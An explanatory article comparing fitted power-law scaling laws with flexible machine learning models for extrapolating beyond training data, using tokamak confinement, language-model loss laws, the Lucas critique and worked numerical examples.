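# Extrapolation beyond the training data: empirical scaling laws compared with flexible machine learning models

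## Empirical laws, flexible models and the range of the data

Extrapolation is prediction for cases that lie outside the data behind a model. Scientists and engineers often extrapolate because the cases that interest them most are often unmeasured. Two families of model are widely used for this. An empirical scaling law is a short formula with a few constants, which researchers fit to measurements. A flexible model, such as a neural network, learns the shape of the relation from the measurements instead of relying on a fixed formula of this kind. Either can fit the existing data very well and still predict badly outside their range.

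Predicting how well a fusion reactor will hold its heat requires extrapolation when the reactor is larger than any that exists. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine in which magnetic fields hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have split into charged particles. ITER, a tokamak under construction in the south of France, will be twice as large as the largest one now operating, with six times the plasma volume, according to ITER's *FAQs*. It will be years before anyone can check a prediction of how well ITER holds its heat, because the current plan has fusion operation with deuterium starting in 2035, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026).

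The quantity being predicted is the energy confinement time, which is the energy stored in the plasma divided by the power the plasma loses. A plasma that stores 300 megajoules and loses 100 megawatts has a confinement time of three seconds. As Butt, Verdoolaege and colleagues (2026) explain in *Revisiting confinement scalings and fusion performance with a perspective optimized for extrapolation*, designers rely on fitted formulas because no widely accepted theory predicts this time from first principles for a whole reactor. The formulas come from an international database of measurements on existing tokamaks, and they disagree. For ITER, Hall, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Confinement scaling with machine size* that the standard 1998 formula gives 3.62 seconds and a newer one gives 3.07 ± 0.46 seconds.

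A neural network can learn from the same records. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) fitted several networks and a traditional formula in *Power-law-anchored residual learning for H-mode energy confinement time in tokamaks*. Networks often fit data from existing machines more closely than a formula does. Butt and colleagues point out that people usually judge a confinement formula by how well it reproduces the data, although its purpose is to predict confinement in a machine that nobody has built. A close fit to existing data does not show how well either a formula or a network will do this. Companies that train language models have the same problem when they use results from small models to predict a much larger one.

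### The power law and its logarithm

Most empirical scaling laws are power laws. With two inputs, the form is

y = C · x₁^a · x₂^b

where y is the outcome, x₁ and x₂ are the inputs, and C, a and b are the constants to fit. The powers a and b are the exponents. In the 1998 confinement formula, which Verdoolaege, Kaye and colleagues, in *First analysis of the updated ITPA global H-mode confinement database*, set out in full, the exponent of the machine's major radius is 1.97 and the exponent of the power it loses is −0.69. Doubling the radius, with everything else fixed, therefore multiplies the confinement time by 2^1.97, or about 3.9. Doubling the lost power multiplies it by about 0.62.

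Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log y = log C + a · log x₁ + b · log x₂

which is a linear equation in the logarithms. Ordinary linear regression can now find the constants: it picks the values that make the sum of squared differences between the measured and predicted log y as small as possible. With a single input the exponent is just the slope of a straight line on logarithmic axes. If y is 3 at x = 1 and 12 at x = 2, the slope is log(12/3) / log(2/1) = 2, and the law is y = 3x². At x = 10 the law gives 300. Nothing in the arithmetic warns that x = 10 is five times the largest measured value.

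Taking the logarithm also means that a prediction 10% too high counts as the same error whether the true value is 0.1 seconds or 3 seconds, which suits data from machines of very different sizes. However, the transformation skews the distribution of the measurement errors, and Verdoolaege and colleagues tried a regression method less sensitive to this skew.

How far a power law can be trusted beyond the range of its data depends partly on where the law came from. The period of a pendulum is proportional to the square root of its length, and this exponent of one half follows from Newton's laws. The derivation assumes small swings, so it also shows where the law will stop working. Few laws in engineering have this much theoretical support.

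More often, physics suggests the form of a law and experiment has to supply the numbers. One such approach in fusion starts from the principle that confinement depends only on dimensionless variables, which are combinations of measured quantities whose units cancel. An example is the radius of the spirals that ions trace around the magnetic field, divided by the radius of the plasma. Measurements on existing machines supply the exponent. In *Comparison of ITER Performance Predicted by Semi-Empirical and Theory-Based Transport Models*, Mukhovatov, Shimomura and colleagues compare this approach with an ordinary empirical fit and with simulations based on theories of turbulence. Even the simulations needed a value for the temperature near the plasma's edge, and the available estimates for ITER varied widely.

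That leaves formulas chosen because they fit the data. Hall and colleagues describe confinement laws as "derived strictly from experimental observations", which is what "empirical scaling law" means. The boundary with theory is a little blurry, because the exponents of the 1998 formula come from regression but also satisfy a constraint from the dimensionless principle. Still, no theory requires the exponents to stay the same in a larger machine.

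### Models that learn their own shape

A neural network passes the inputs through layers of simple units. In the common design, each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives and applies a fixed curve to the result. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error on the training data. With enough units, the network can take on almost any smooth shape. It can also have many more fitted constants than an empirical law. In the fusion work of Wang and colleagues, the power law has ten, one for each of nine inputs plus C, while a small network for the same task has about 640.

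Tree ensembles, such as random forests and gradient-boosted trees, average or add up the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree splits the training cases into groups by a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the radius exceeds two metres. For a new case, it predicts the average outcome of the training cases in the same group.

A Gaussian process predicts the outcome of a new case as a weighted combination of the outcomes in the training data, with weights that depend on how similar the inputs are. It also returns an error bar, which normally widens as the new case moves away from the data.

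Neural networks, decision trees and Gaussian processes are all more flexible than a power law, but their assumptions still determine what they predict where they have no data. A network's predictions there depend on the shape of its curves, a tree's on the averages it takes, and a Gaussian process's on how it measures similarity.

### Inside both ranges, outside the data

A prediction from one input is an extrapolation if the input's value is above the largest measured one or below the smallest. This is easy to check, but applying the same check separately to each of two inputs can miss an extrapolation.

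A hypothetical dataset contains five tokamaks with radii of 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 metres, each with a plasma current, in millions of amperes, equal to its radius in metres. A proposed compact machine would have a radius of 1.5 metres and a current of 3 million amperes. Both values appear in the data, but no machine in the data has that combination or anything close to it.

Consider the current I and the radius R in two possible laws, y = I · R² and y = I² · R. On the five existing machines I equals R, so both laws reduce to R³ and agree exactly. For the compact machine, the first predicts 6.75 and the second 13.5, and the data give no reason to prefer either.

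Inputs in real data are correlated, though rarely perfectly. In the main subset of the fusion database, Verdoolaege and colleagues report a correlation of 0.83 between the logarithms of current and lost power, and 0.69 between those of current and radius, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. They warn that predictions may become sensitive to small changes in the exponents when a planned machine departs from this pattern of correlation.

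A common geometric definition that handles such cases uses the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the data points. In two dimensions, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around them. SAS (2019), the statistics software company, defines a prediction inside the hull as interpolation and any other prediction as extrapolation, even if every input is within its own range. In ecology, where researchers predict animal numbers at places nobody has surveyed, Conn, Johnson and Boveng proposed a related hull in *On Extrapolating Past the Range of Observed Data* as a check on which predictions to rely on.

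Falling outside the convex hull of the training data is a useful warning when there are few inputs, but close to useless when there are many. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, showed that the number of training cases has to grow exponentially with the number of inputs if new cases are to keep falling inside the hull. For points spread evenly through a ball, the threshold is roughly 2^(d/2)/d cases for d inputs, or about 11 trillion cases for 100 inputs. By this definition, practically every photograph given to an image classifier is an extrapolation, yet image classifiers work well. Even with few inputs, predictions outside the hull can be accurate. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that a case just outside the hull but near known points can be easier to predict than one inside it where data are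 sparse. The distance and direction of a new case from the data matter as well as whether it falls outside the hull.

### Measuring the error

Suppose three test machines have true confinement times of 1, 2 and 3 seconds, and a model predicts 1.2, 1.8 and 3.3. Three error measures are in common use:

- Root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error, here √((0.04 + 0.04 + 0.09)/3), or 0.24 seconds.
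- Mean absolute percentage error is the average size of the error as a share of the true value, here the average of 20%, 10% and 10%, or 13%.
- R² is 1 minus the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared deviations of the true values from their own mean, here 1 − 0.17/2, or 0.92.

A model with perfect predictions has an R² of 1, one that always predicts the mean of the test outcomes has an R² of 0, and one that does worse than that has a negative R². R² depends heavily on how varied the test cases are. If the true times were 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 seconds and the model made the same three errors in seconds, the RMSE would still be 0.24 and the percentage error would fall slightly, to 12%, but R² would drop to −7.5. Choosing a measure therefore requires care when the test cases come from a single machine or a narrow group.

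### Three gaps

People who say that a model "doesn't generalise" can mean several different things. The table gives invented percentage errors for three models of confinement time. The first column is the error on the experiments in the training data. The second is the error on randomly held-out experiments from the same machines, which is an in-distribution test. The third is the error on larger machines that were absent from training, which is an out-of-distribution test.

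| Model | Training data | In-distribution test | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 5% | 8% | 30% |
| Power law, several inputs | 12% | 12% | 20% |
| Power law, one input | 40% | 40% | 43% |

The network's error rises by 3 points from the first column to the second because of overfitting. The network has learned some chance features of its training cases along with the real pattern. More experiments on the same machines would probably help.

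Its error rises by 22 points from the second column to the third. This increase is the shift gap, the difference between a model's error on an out-of-distribution test and its error on an in-distribution test. More experiments on the same machines may not reduce it. A network that doesn't overfit can still have a very large shift gap, so a good result on randomly held-out data is no evidence that the network will predict accurately for the larger machines.

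Anyone choosing a model needs to compare the results down the third column, where the law with several inputs beats the network by 10 points, although the network won the in-distribution test by 4. The shift gap alone would have picked the wrong model. The one-input law has the worst predictions but the smallest gap, at 3 points, because it already predicts poorly in distribution and has little accuracy to lose. A shift gap can also grow for reasons unrelated to the model, such as noisier measurements on the larger machines. Comparing two models on the same test cases largely removes that problem.

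### New inputs or a changed relation

A shift gap can have two causes. In what statisticians call covariate shift, the new cases have unfamiliar inputs but the relation between inputs and outcome stays the same. In concept shift, the relation itself changes, so the same inputs lead to a different outcome. A change in the process that produces the outcome is more plainly called regime change. Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2024), in *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, express the difference through the coefficients of a linear regression, which stay fixed under covariate shift but change under concept shift. When a power law is written in logarithms, those coefficients are the exponents. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) adds a change in the mix of outcomes as a further category.

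If only the inputs are new, a model with the right form can still predict well, at least when the shift is mild. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the wrong form causes trouble because a formula that is slightly off where the data are dense may be far off elsewhere. If the relation between input and outcome has changed, even a model with the right form and perfectly estimated constants will fail, and more old data can make its predictions worse. Suppose the outcome used to rise by 2 for each unit of input and now rises by 0.5. A model fitted to unlimited old data learns the slope of 2 and is wrong by 1.5 per unit, while a model that uses no data and always predicts zero is wrong by only 0.5.

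In real extrapolation the two causes can be hard to tell apart. When water flows slowly through a pipe, the pressure it loses is proportional to its speed. At high speed the flow becomes turbulent and the loss grows roughly with the square of the speed. An engineer who fitted a power law to slow flow would find an exponent of 1 and predict far too small a loss for fast flow. The slow-flow data are consistent with calling this a regime change, since the process is different at high speed, but the error could equally be described as fitting the wrong formula to a single relation with a bend in it.

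The ambiguity has a mathematical reason. The usual definition of a changed relation compares the old relation with the new one at the same inputs. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that this definition fails where the new inputs lie outside the region that the old data cover, because the old data don't determine a relation there. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) divides a shift gap between the two causes with a method that has the same limit, since it relies on inputs that both sets of data share. Chen and Xia instead match each new case with nearby old cases and compare their outcomes, but this requires outcomes for the new cases, which don't exist for a reactor that has never run.

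## How a fitted law fails outside its range

A fitted power law can be badly wrong outside the range of its data even when the relation between input and outcome never changes and every measurement is perfect. This happens when the true relation isn't a power law but looks like one over a short range.

### A wrong form that fits well

Suppose the true relation is

y = x / (1 + x/50)

For small x, y is nearly equal to x. For large x, y levels off and approaches 50. An experimenter who doesn't know this measures y without error at x = 1, 2, 4 and 8, and fits a power law.

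The natural logarithms of x are 0, 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079, and those of y are −0.020, 0.654, 1.309 and 1.931. The least-squares slope is the sum of the products of the two sets of deviations from their means, divided by the sum of the squared deviations of ln x. That is 2.255/2.402, or 0.939. The line must pass through the point of the two means, (1.040, 0.969), so its height at ln x = 0 is 0.969 − 0.939 × 1.040, or −0.008. Undoing the logarithm gives C = 0.992, and the fitted law is

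y = 0.992 · x^0.939

Its R² on the logarithms is 0.9997.

| x | True y | Fitted law | Fitted ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.980 | 0.992 | 1.012 |
| 2 | 1.923 | 1.903 | 0.989 |
| 4 | 3.704 | 3.647 | 0.985 |
| 8 | 6.897 | 6.992 | 1.014 |
| 16 | 12.1 | 13.4 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 33.3 | 74.9 | 2.25 |
| 1,000 | 47.6 | 651 | 13.7 |

The law is accurate to within about 1.5% across the range of the data, but at x = 1,000 it is wrong by a factor of nearly 14.

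The fitted law fails because the true curve has no single exponent. Its slope on logarithmic axes is 1/(1 + x/50), which falls from 0.98 at x = 1 to 0.86 at x = 8 and 0.05 at x = 1,000. The fitted 0.939 is a kind of average over the first part of that decline. Almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough range. Riedel (2018), in *On Dimensionally Correct Power Law Scaling Expressions for L Mode Confinement*, describes tokamak power laws as the first step of a Taylor expansion, a straight-line approximation to the real relation around the centre of the database. On this view, the approximation should be expected to break down far from the centre.

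Across the four points, the law is too high at both ends and too low in the middle, which is a sign of a curve. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, recommends looking for systematic patterns like this in the residuals, the differences between measured and fitted values. That would work here if the measurements were perfect, but measurement errors of 5% would hide a pattern of 1.5%.

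The fitted law in the example overpredicts because the true slope falls, but a fitted law can also underpredict when the true slope rises. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) studies how the number of failures in AI models might grow with model size. It proves that if the true relationship is a sum of power laws with positive coefficients and different exponents, a single power law fitted to it underpredicts everywhere above the fitted range. In y = x + x²/100, for example, the second term adds 8% to the first at x = 8, but is ten times as large as the first at x = 1,000.

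### How an error in the exponent grows

Even a law of the right form has an exponent that somebody had to estimate. Suppose the fit is accurate at some point x₀ near the centre of the data, and the fitted exponent is too high by δ. Then

error in ln y = δ · ln(x/x₀)

With δ = 0.05, the prediction is 12% too high at ten times x₀. At a hundred times x₀, the error in ln y is 0.05 × 4.61 = 0.23, so the prediction is 26% too high. At a million times x₀, the prediction is double the true value.

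Regression theory gives the likely size of such errors. Write u for ln x, ū for the mean of the n measured values of u, and S for the sum of their squared deviations from ū. If the measurements of ln y scatter around the true line with standard deviation σ, the variance of the predicted ln y at a new point u* is

σ² · [1/n + (u* − ū)²/S]

The first term comes from uncertainty about the height of the line, and the second from uncertainty about its slope. Far from the data, the second term dominates. Predicting a single new measurement, which has scatter of its own, adds another σ² to the variance. An experimenter can halve the slope's contribution to the standard deviation by spreading the same number of measurements over twice the logarithmic range, which makes S four times as large.

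Measurements at the ends of the range matter most. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, work out how far an error in one measurement moves the prediction. The multiplier for measurement j is

1/n + (u* − ū)(u_j − ū)/S

In the four-point example, a measurement 1% too high at x = 8 would raise the prediction at x = 1,000 by about 2.8%, while the same error at x = 4 would raise it by 1.1%.

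The constant C can be much less certain than the exponent, because C is the law's value at x = 1, which may be very far from the data in the chosen units. *On the survival of the quantum depletion of a condensate after release* (2021) describes several power-law fits to the density of an ultracold helium cloud. The exponents averaged 4.2, with a standard deviation of 0.4, while the values of C spanned more than six orders of magnitude. The error bars from the individual fits, each made with the exponent held fixed, were too small to see on the graph. The paper concludes that a reliable exponent requires data covering several orders of magnitude, which the helium experiments didn't have.

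### What the usual interval leaves out

Statistical software usually reports a prediction interval, a range that should contain a new measurement with a stated probability. For the four-point fit, the σ estimated from the residuals is 0.019. The 95% interval at x = 1,000 runs from about 475 to 890, but the true value is 48.

The arithmetic is correct, but the formula assumes that the true relation is a straight line in the logarithms and that the residuals are random scatter around it. In the example, the residuals come entirely from the wrong form. They are small because the form is nearly right inside the range, so the software estimates a small σ and returns a narrow interval. Riedel gives the same warning about confinement formulas applied over too wide a range, where the analysis treats systematic errors of form as random.

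*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) rightly states that its forecast band, which widens with logarithmic distance from the data, holds only if the power law and its assumed floor are correct. Such a band is still useful for ruling out forecasts, because a forecast that is too uncertain even under favourable assumptions is too uncertain to use. A narrow band far from the data is much weaker evidence that a forecast is reliable.

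### Inputs that rise together

When a law has several inputs, the data may also fail to separate their effects, as with the five hypothetical tokamaks whose current always equalled their radius. If the inputs are highly but not perfectly correlated, regression gives separate exponents, but they can be very uncertain.

Take the law ln y = c + a·u + b·v, where u and v are the logarithms of two inputs with equal spread and correlation r. The standard error of a, meaning the typical size of its error from chance scatter, is

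σ / √(S · (1 − r²))

where S is again the sum of squared deviations, now of u. As r approaches 1, this grows without limit.

Suppose there are 40 measurements, with 10% scatter in y, a standard deviation of 0.5 in each of u and v, and a correlation of 0.99 between u and v. Then S is 10, and a and b each have a standard error of 0.22. Their sum has a standard error of only 0.03, because if a is too high, b is too low by almost the same amount. Their difference has a standard error of 0.45.

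If a new design doubles both inputs relative to the centre of the data, the prediction depends only on the sum of the exponents, and uncertainty about the exponents adds about 2% to its error. If a design doubles the first input and halves the second, the prediction depends on the difference between the exponents, and the same uncertainty adds about 36%. The error is larger for the second design because it breaks the correlation between the inputs, and the data determined the separate exponents poorly.

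Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, tested this on small language models. A common law for such models predicts the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, from the number of its adjustable weights N and the number of tokens (pieces of text) D it trains on:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Researchers often increase N and D together, with D = kN. If α and β are also equal, the two terms merge into (A + B/k^α)/N^α. The data then determine only A + B/k^α, so different pairs of A and B that give the same value fit equally well.

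The experiment compared two sets of training runs of similar size. In one, D was always between one and five times N, at twelve fixed ratios. The other crossed ten model sizes with twelve amounts of text. Laws fitted to the first set matched their own training data better, with an average R² of 0.985 against 0.953, but matched held-out runs worse, with 0.837 against 0.932. On one collection of text, the first fit implied that a hundredfold increase in computation called for a model about 5 times as large, while the second implied one about 23 times as large.

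The size of the benefit depends on where the predictions are made, and correlated data are fairly harmless if the new case follows the same correlation. When Kricheli and colleagues looked only at held-out runs near the fixed ratios, the crossed design did better in 72% of comparisons, down from 97% overall. In other groups' published data, where even the more correlated subsets contained several ratios, reducing the correlation further improved predictions only about half the time.

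### Missing variables and changed regimes

An unrecorded input can cause a similar error. Suppose the true relation is ln y = a·ln x + g·ln z, but the database has no column for z. If z grew as x^m in the existing cases, regression on x alone gives an exponent of a + g·m. With a = 1, g = −0.5 and m = 1, the fitted exponent is 0.5. The law predicts well as long as z stays proportional to x. If a new system has ten times the x but the same z, the law predicts that y will increase by a factor of 3.2, when it actually increases by a factor of 10.

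A possible example comes from tokamaks. Riedel fitted 1,346 records from experiments with different heating methods and arrangements at the plasma's edge, and found an exponent of −0.42 for the ratio of the machine's major radius to its minor radius. Fitting only the 705 records that shared one heating method and one edge arrangement gave +0.39. Riedel found it hard to believe that the effect of shape differs so much between types of experiment. The first exponent may reflect differences between the experiments that the formula left out.

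A regime change is worse, because adding the missing variable to the old data may not help. In the classic statement of this problem, *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas criticised the use of fitted models to compare government policies. People decide how much to save, invest and produce partly based on what they expect. A new policy changes those expectations, and so changes the relations that economists fitted under the old policy.

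The main example is the Phillips curve, a fitted relation in which higher inflation goes with lower unemployment and higher output. In Lucas's model, each producer sees the price of its own product but can't immediately tell whether a rise reflects stronger demand for that product or a general rise in prices. Producers therefore increase output somewhat whenever prices rise more than they expected. Suppose average inflation is π and everybody knows it. Then

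output above trend = k · (inflation − π)

where k is a positive constant. An economist who fits data from a period of stable π will find a reliable upward-sloping line.

With k = 0.5 and π = 2%, a year of 6% inflation goes with output 2% above trend. A government that relied on this relation and made 6% inflation permanent would not keep output 2% above trend. Once people expected 6%, π would be 6%, and output would return to trend. The slope k can also change. If general prices become more volatile, producers learn to attribute more of any price rise to inflation, and k falls.

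In this example, 6% inflation may be within the range of the data. The data may include several such years, and the fitted line may have predicted output correctly in all of them. The failure is concept shift, and Lucas says explicitly that it would remain a problem even if economists knew the old relation perfectly.

The paper also explains why a good forecasting record is weak evidence that an equation can predict the effects of a new policy. Forecasters at the time kept adjusting their equations in response to recent errors. This works well over a few quarters if the relation drifts slowly, but it provides no information about where the relation will end up under a new policy. Lucas thought economists could still estimate the effects of policies that follow stable, publicly understood rules, if their models include how behaviour depends on the rule.

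### Floors and ceilings

A pure power law with a positive exponent rises without limit, and one with a negative exponent falls towards zero. Many real quantities do neither. The four-point example has a ceiling of 50. A language model's loss probably has a floor above zero, because nobody can predict the next word with certainty.

The usual remedy for a floor is to add a constant, as with E in the language-model law. However, data from the steep part of the curve say little about where the floor is. Compare two hypothetical laws:

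P: y = 4 · x^−0.1

Q: y = 1 + 3.03 · x^−0.147

Laws P and Q differ by less than 1% between x = 1 and x = 100. Law P reaches y = 1.2 at x of about 170,000, while law Q reaches it at about 107 million, more than 600 times as high. Law Q never reaches y = 0.9. The exponents also differ, because assuming a higher floor forces the rest of the curve to fall faster. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns about this distortion of the exponent.

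Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much the predictions of similarly good fits can differ for the laws with floors that developers use to plan language models. On synthetic data, two fits were both within 1% of the best achievable fitting error. Extended to 300 times the training range, they differed 74.6-fold in the computation needed to reach the same loss. On four sets of real training runs, fits at least as good as the one from a standard procedure differed by 14-fold to 146-fold. Part of this spread arose because the standard procedure missed the best fit, leaving a fitting error 2% to 180% higher. The synthetic result shows that better optimisation alone wouldn't remove the ambiguity.

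Lourie and colleagues found the same weakness by repeating the estimation on independent samples of small models. The fitted curves agreed near the data but diverged further out, mainly because the estimated floors varied so much. In a comparison of two network designs, one appeared to overtake the other at sizes beyond those tested when each had its own fitted floor, but not when they shared one. Lourie and colleagues advise relying on comparisons near the data, because estimates of the floor aren't reliable until the curve begins to flatten.

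### Exponents that units determine

Some power laws hold far outside the range of the measurements behind them. In the clearest cases, the exponents follow from the units of the quantities and don't need to be fitted.

The pendulum's exponent of one half is an example. The period t could depend on the length λ, the strength of gravity g and the largest angle of the swing θ. Length has units of metres, gravity has metres per second squared, and an angle has no units. If t is proportional to λ^p · g^q, the metres cancel only if p + q = 0, and the result is in seconds only if −2q = 1. So q = −½ and p = ½, and Hanche-Olsen (2004) gives the general result as

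t = f(θ) · √(λ/g)

where f is some function of the angle. Someone who times a one-metre pendulum at two seconds can predict 20 seconds for a hundred-metre pendulum swinging through the same angle, without having tested any other length.

The Buckingham theorem generalises this. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Buckingham Pi Theorem in Dimensional Analysis* states that if n quantities are related by an equation whose units balance, and their units involve k basic dimensions, then n − k independent dimensionless variables are enough to express the relation. The pendulum has four quantities and two dimensions, length and time, which leaves two dimensionless variables, t·√(g/λ) and θ.

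Using dimensionless variables can allow results to be applied beyond the range of tested sizes. Physics Today's *Dynamic similarity, the dimensionless science* gives the example of a small model of an aircraft wing. Measurements on the model apply to the full-size wing if all the lengths, including surface roughness, are in proportion and the relevant dimensionless variables have the same values for both. The full-size wing is then larger than anything tested, but its dimensionless values are within the tested range. Learned models use dimensionless inputs for the same reason.

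Dimensional analysis does not determine f, so timing a pendulum only at small angles does not show how long wide swings take. At 90 degrees, the period is 18% longer than at small angles. The method also requires a complete list of the relevant quantities. If air resistance matters, the list above is incomplete and the exponent of one half is no longer guaranteed.

Partial knowledge of the physics can still improve an empirical law. When Riedel required the exponents of a confinement formula to satisfy a dimensional constraint from plasma physics, the uncertainty of the prediction fell significantly for one proposed compact tokamak but only slightly for ITER.

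### The range over which a power law should hold

Dimensional analysis often leaves several dimensionless variables, and one of them may be extremely large or small in the situations of interest. The mathematician Grigory Barenblatt classified what can happen then into three cases, which *Origin of the power-law profile in a core-collapsing galactic globular-cluster model* (2025) sets out.

- In complete similarity, the relation settles to a finite, nonzero limit, and the extreme variable drops out. For small swings of a pendulum, f(θ) approaches 2π, and the angle stops mattering.
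- In incomplete similarity, the relation heads towards zero or infinity, but does so as a power of the extreme variable. A power law holds, but dimensional analysis can't supply its exponent.
- Otherwise there is no such simplification, and no reason to expect a power law.

An empirical scaling law shows at best incomplete similarity, so its exponents have to come from a fuller theory or from data. *AI Buckingham* (2026) describes software that learns the exponents together with the dimensionless variables.

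Such laws hold in a range that Barenblatt calls intermediate asymptotics, where the regularity appears at an intermediate distance in space or time (Barenblatt, 2003). For example, when a drop of dye spreads in a tank of still water, the shape of the drop matters at first. Once the dye has spread so far that its original shape no longer matters, its width grows as the square root of time until it reaches the walls and stops growing. An experimenter who knows the size of the tank and how fast the dye spreads can estimate in advance when the square-root law will fail.

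The four-point example has the same structure. In terms of the dimensionless variable s = x/50, the true relation is y/50 = s/(1 + s). This is close to y = x when s is far below 1, a power law with exponent 1, and close to y = 50 when s is far above 1, a power law with exponent 0. The measurements cover s from 0.02 to 0.16, where the first law is starting to fail, so the fitted exponent of 0.939 matches neither exponent. Someone who knew that 50 was an important scale in this system would have known not to trust the fit at 1,000. That scale can't be read from the fit and has to come from knowledge of what else is in the system, such as the walls of the tank.

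### Are laws with few parameters safer?

A formula with few constants usually has low variance, meaning that its predictions would change little if someone repeated the measurements and refitted it. Leaving aside noise in the new measurement, the expected squared error of a prediction is this variance plus the squared bias, where bias is the difference between the average prediction over such refits and the truth. The common defence of simple laws, that they can't overfit much because they have few constants, is therefore partly right.

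If the four measurements in the example had 2% noise, the fitted law's predictions at x = 1,000 would vary by only about 8% from one repetition to another, but they would all be about 14 times too high. More measurements at the same four points would reduce the variation but not the 14-fold bias. The bias also grows without limit. At large enough x, each further tenfold increase in x multiplies the overprediction by about 8.7. The power law's small number of constants does not prevent this bias, although a flexible model trained on the same four points has its own problems at x = 1,000.

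Even a law with few constants can have high variance. The laws that Mlodozeniec and Frei fitted to real training runs have only five constants, yet the range of plausible forecasts was enormous. The variance depends on whether the data determine the constants, and they may not, even for a short formula, if it has a floor or correlated inputs.

Some direct evidence favours power laws with fewer inputs. Butt and colleagues ordered tokamaks by starting date and predicted each new one using power laws fitted to the earlier machines. The prediction error fell as they added inputs up to three, then rose, although a separate measure of bias was lowest at five. The usual nine or ten inputs were therefore too many for this purpose. This is a good reason to prefer fewer inputs in a power law, but the comparison included only power laws, so it does not show how wrong that form could be for a reactor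 much larger than any machine in the sequence.

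## How flexible models behave outside their training data

A power law keeps the same exponent beyond the data. A flexible model has no single formula to continue, so its predictions outside the data depend heavily on how it is built. In the four-point example, where y = x/(1 + x/50) is measured at x = 1, 2, 4 and 8, the fitted power law predicts about 650 at x = 1,000, while the true value is about 48.

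### Flat, straight or curved

A decision tree's predictions are averages of training outcomes, so they cannot exceed the largest of those outcomes. In the example, a tree that gives each point its own group places every x above 6 in the same group as x = 8, so it predicts 6.9 at both x = 1,000 and x = 1,000,000. A random forest fits each of its trees to a random resample of the data. With only four points, about 32% of the resamples leave out x = 8, which lowers the forest's prediction to about 5.8.

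Neural networks made of ReLU units instead extrapolate roughly in straight lines. A ReLU unit outputs its input if the input is positive, and zero otherwise. As a case moves away from the origin in a fixed direction, each unit in a network with one hidden layer switches on or off at most once. After the last switch, the prediction is a sum of straight lines, so it is also a straight line, with a slope that can depend on the direction. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that predictions became close to linear almost immediately outside the training data. Straight lines fitted to the predictions there always had an R² above 0.99. The networks therefore failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. The researchers also proved that, for extremely wide networks with one hidden layer, the slope approaches its final value at a rate inversely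 proportional to distance.

In the example, a piecewise-linear model that keeps the slope between its last two points predicts about 800. The same model fitted to the logarithms predicts about 520. Because a ReLU network is piecewise linear, one trained on logarithms becomes a power law far from the data. The exponent here is 0.897, the slope at the edge of the data. This is a little better than the overall fit's 0.939 because the true slope is falling.

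Other networks use saturating units such as tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off for large inputs. If all the units in the last hidden layer level off, so does the prediction. Xu and colleagues found that tanh networks extrapolated well when the true function was itself a tanh and the training range was wide enough. In the example, a single tanh unit, y = 13 · tanh(x/13.5), is within about 2% of all four points. It levels off at 13, while the true curve levels off at 50. The tanh curve can still fit the measurements because they lie so far below 50.

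Far from its training data, a Gaussian process with one of the common similarity measures returns to its prior mean, the value it predicts in the absence of data. A distant case has almost no similarity to any training case, so the training outcomes get almost no weight. If the prior mean is the average of the four outcomes, the prediction is 3.4. The error bar also stops widening. With a prior standard deviation of 2.6, the spread of the four outcomes, the 95% interval at any distant x runs from about −1.7 to 8.5, which is far from the true value.

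A cubic spline joins cubic curves smoothly at the data points, and its behavior outside them depends on a boundary rule. A natural spline continues as a straight line and predicts about 770. Under another common rule, "not-a-knot", four points produce one cubic curve, which reaches about 280,000. The two splines differ by less than 0.5% between x = 1 and x = 8.

The networks that Wang and colleagues fitted to fusion data include a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which learns a curve for each connection. Each curve is the sum of a spline and a smooth variant of ReLU. Beyond the spline's grid, the spline drops to zero, so predictions there depend on the ReLU-like term, even if it contributed little to the fit inside the grid.

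| Model fitted to the four points | Prediction at x = 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Gaussian process, prior mean at the training average | 3.4 |
| Random forest | 5.8 |
| Single tree | 6.9 |
| One tanh unit | 13 |
| **True value** | **48** |
| Piecewise-linear, on logarithms | 524 |
| Power law | 651 |
| Natural cubic spline | 773 |
| Piecewise-linear | 799 |
| Cubic spline, not-a-knot | 282,000 |

Some of the models' predictions are too high and others are too low. Choosing a more flexible model wouldn't have helped, because none of the models includes the fact that the curve levels off at 50.

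### Unfamiliar images and text

With photographs, extrapolation usually means handling new arrangements of pixel values that are individually within the usual range. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight datasets of images and text, then tested them on unfamiliar data such as sketches of objects, blurred faces and skin images from another country. They measured how unfamiliar each test set was by training a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. A score of 0.5 means that the classifier cannot tell the two apart, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly.

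As this score rose, the networks' predictions moved towards a constant, which was usually close to the best prediction possible without seeing the input. That best prediction is the average training outcome for a network trained to minimise squared error, and the share of each class in the training data for an ordinary classifier.

A trained layer responds strongly to patterns common in the training data and weakly to others, so the signal from an unfamiliar input shrinks as it passes through the layers. The output then depends mainly on the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input, which in trained networks add up to roughly the best constant prediction. Kang and colleagues observed both effects in real networks and proved versions of them for simplified ones.

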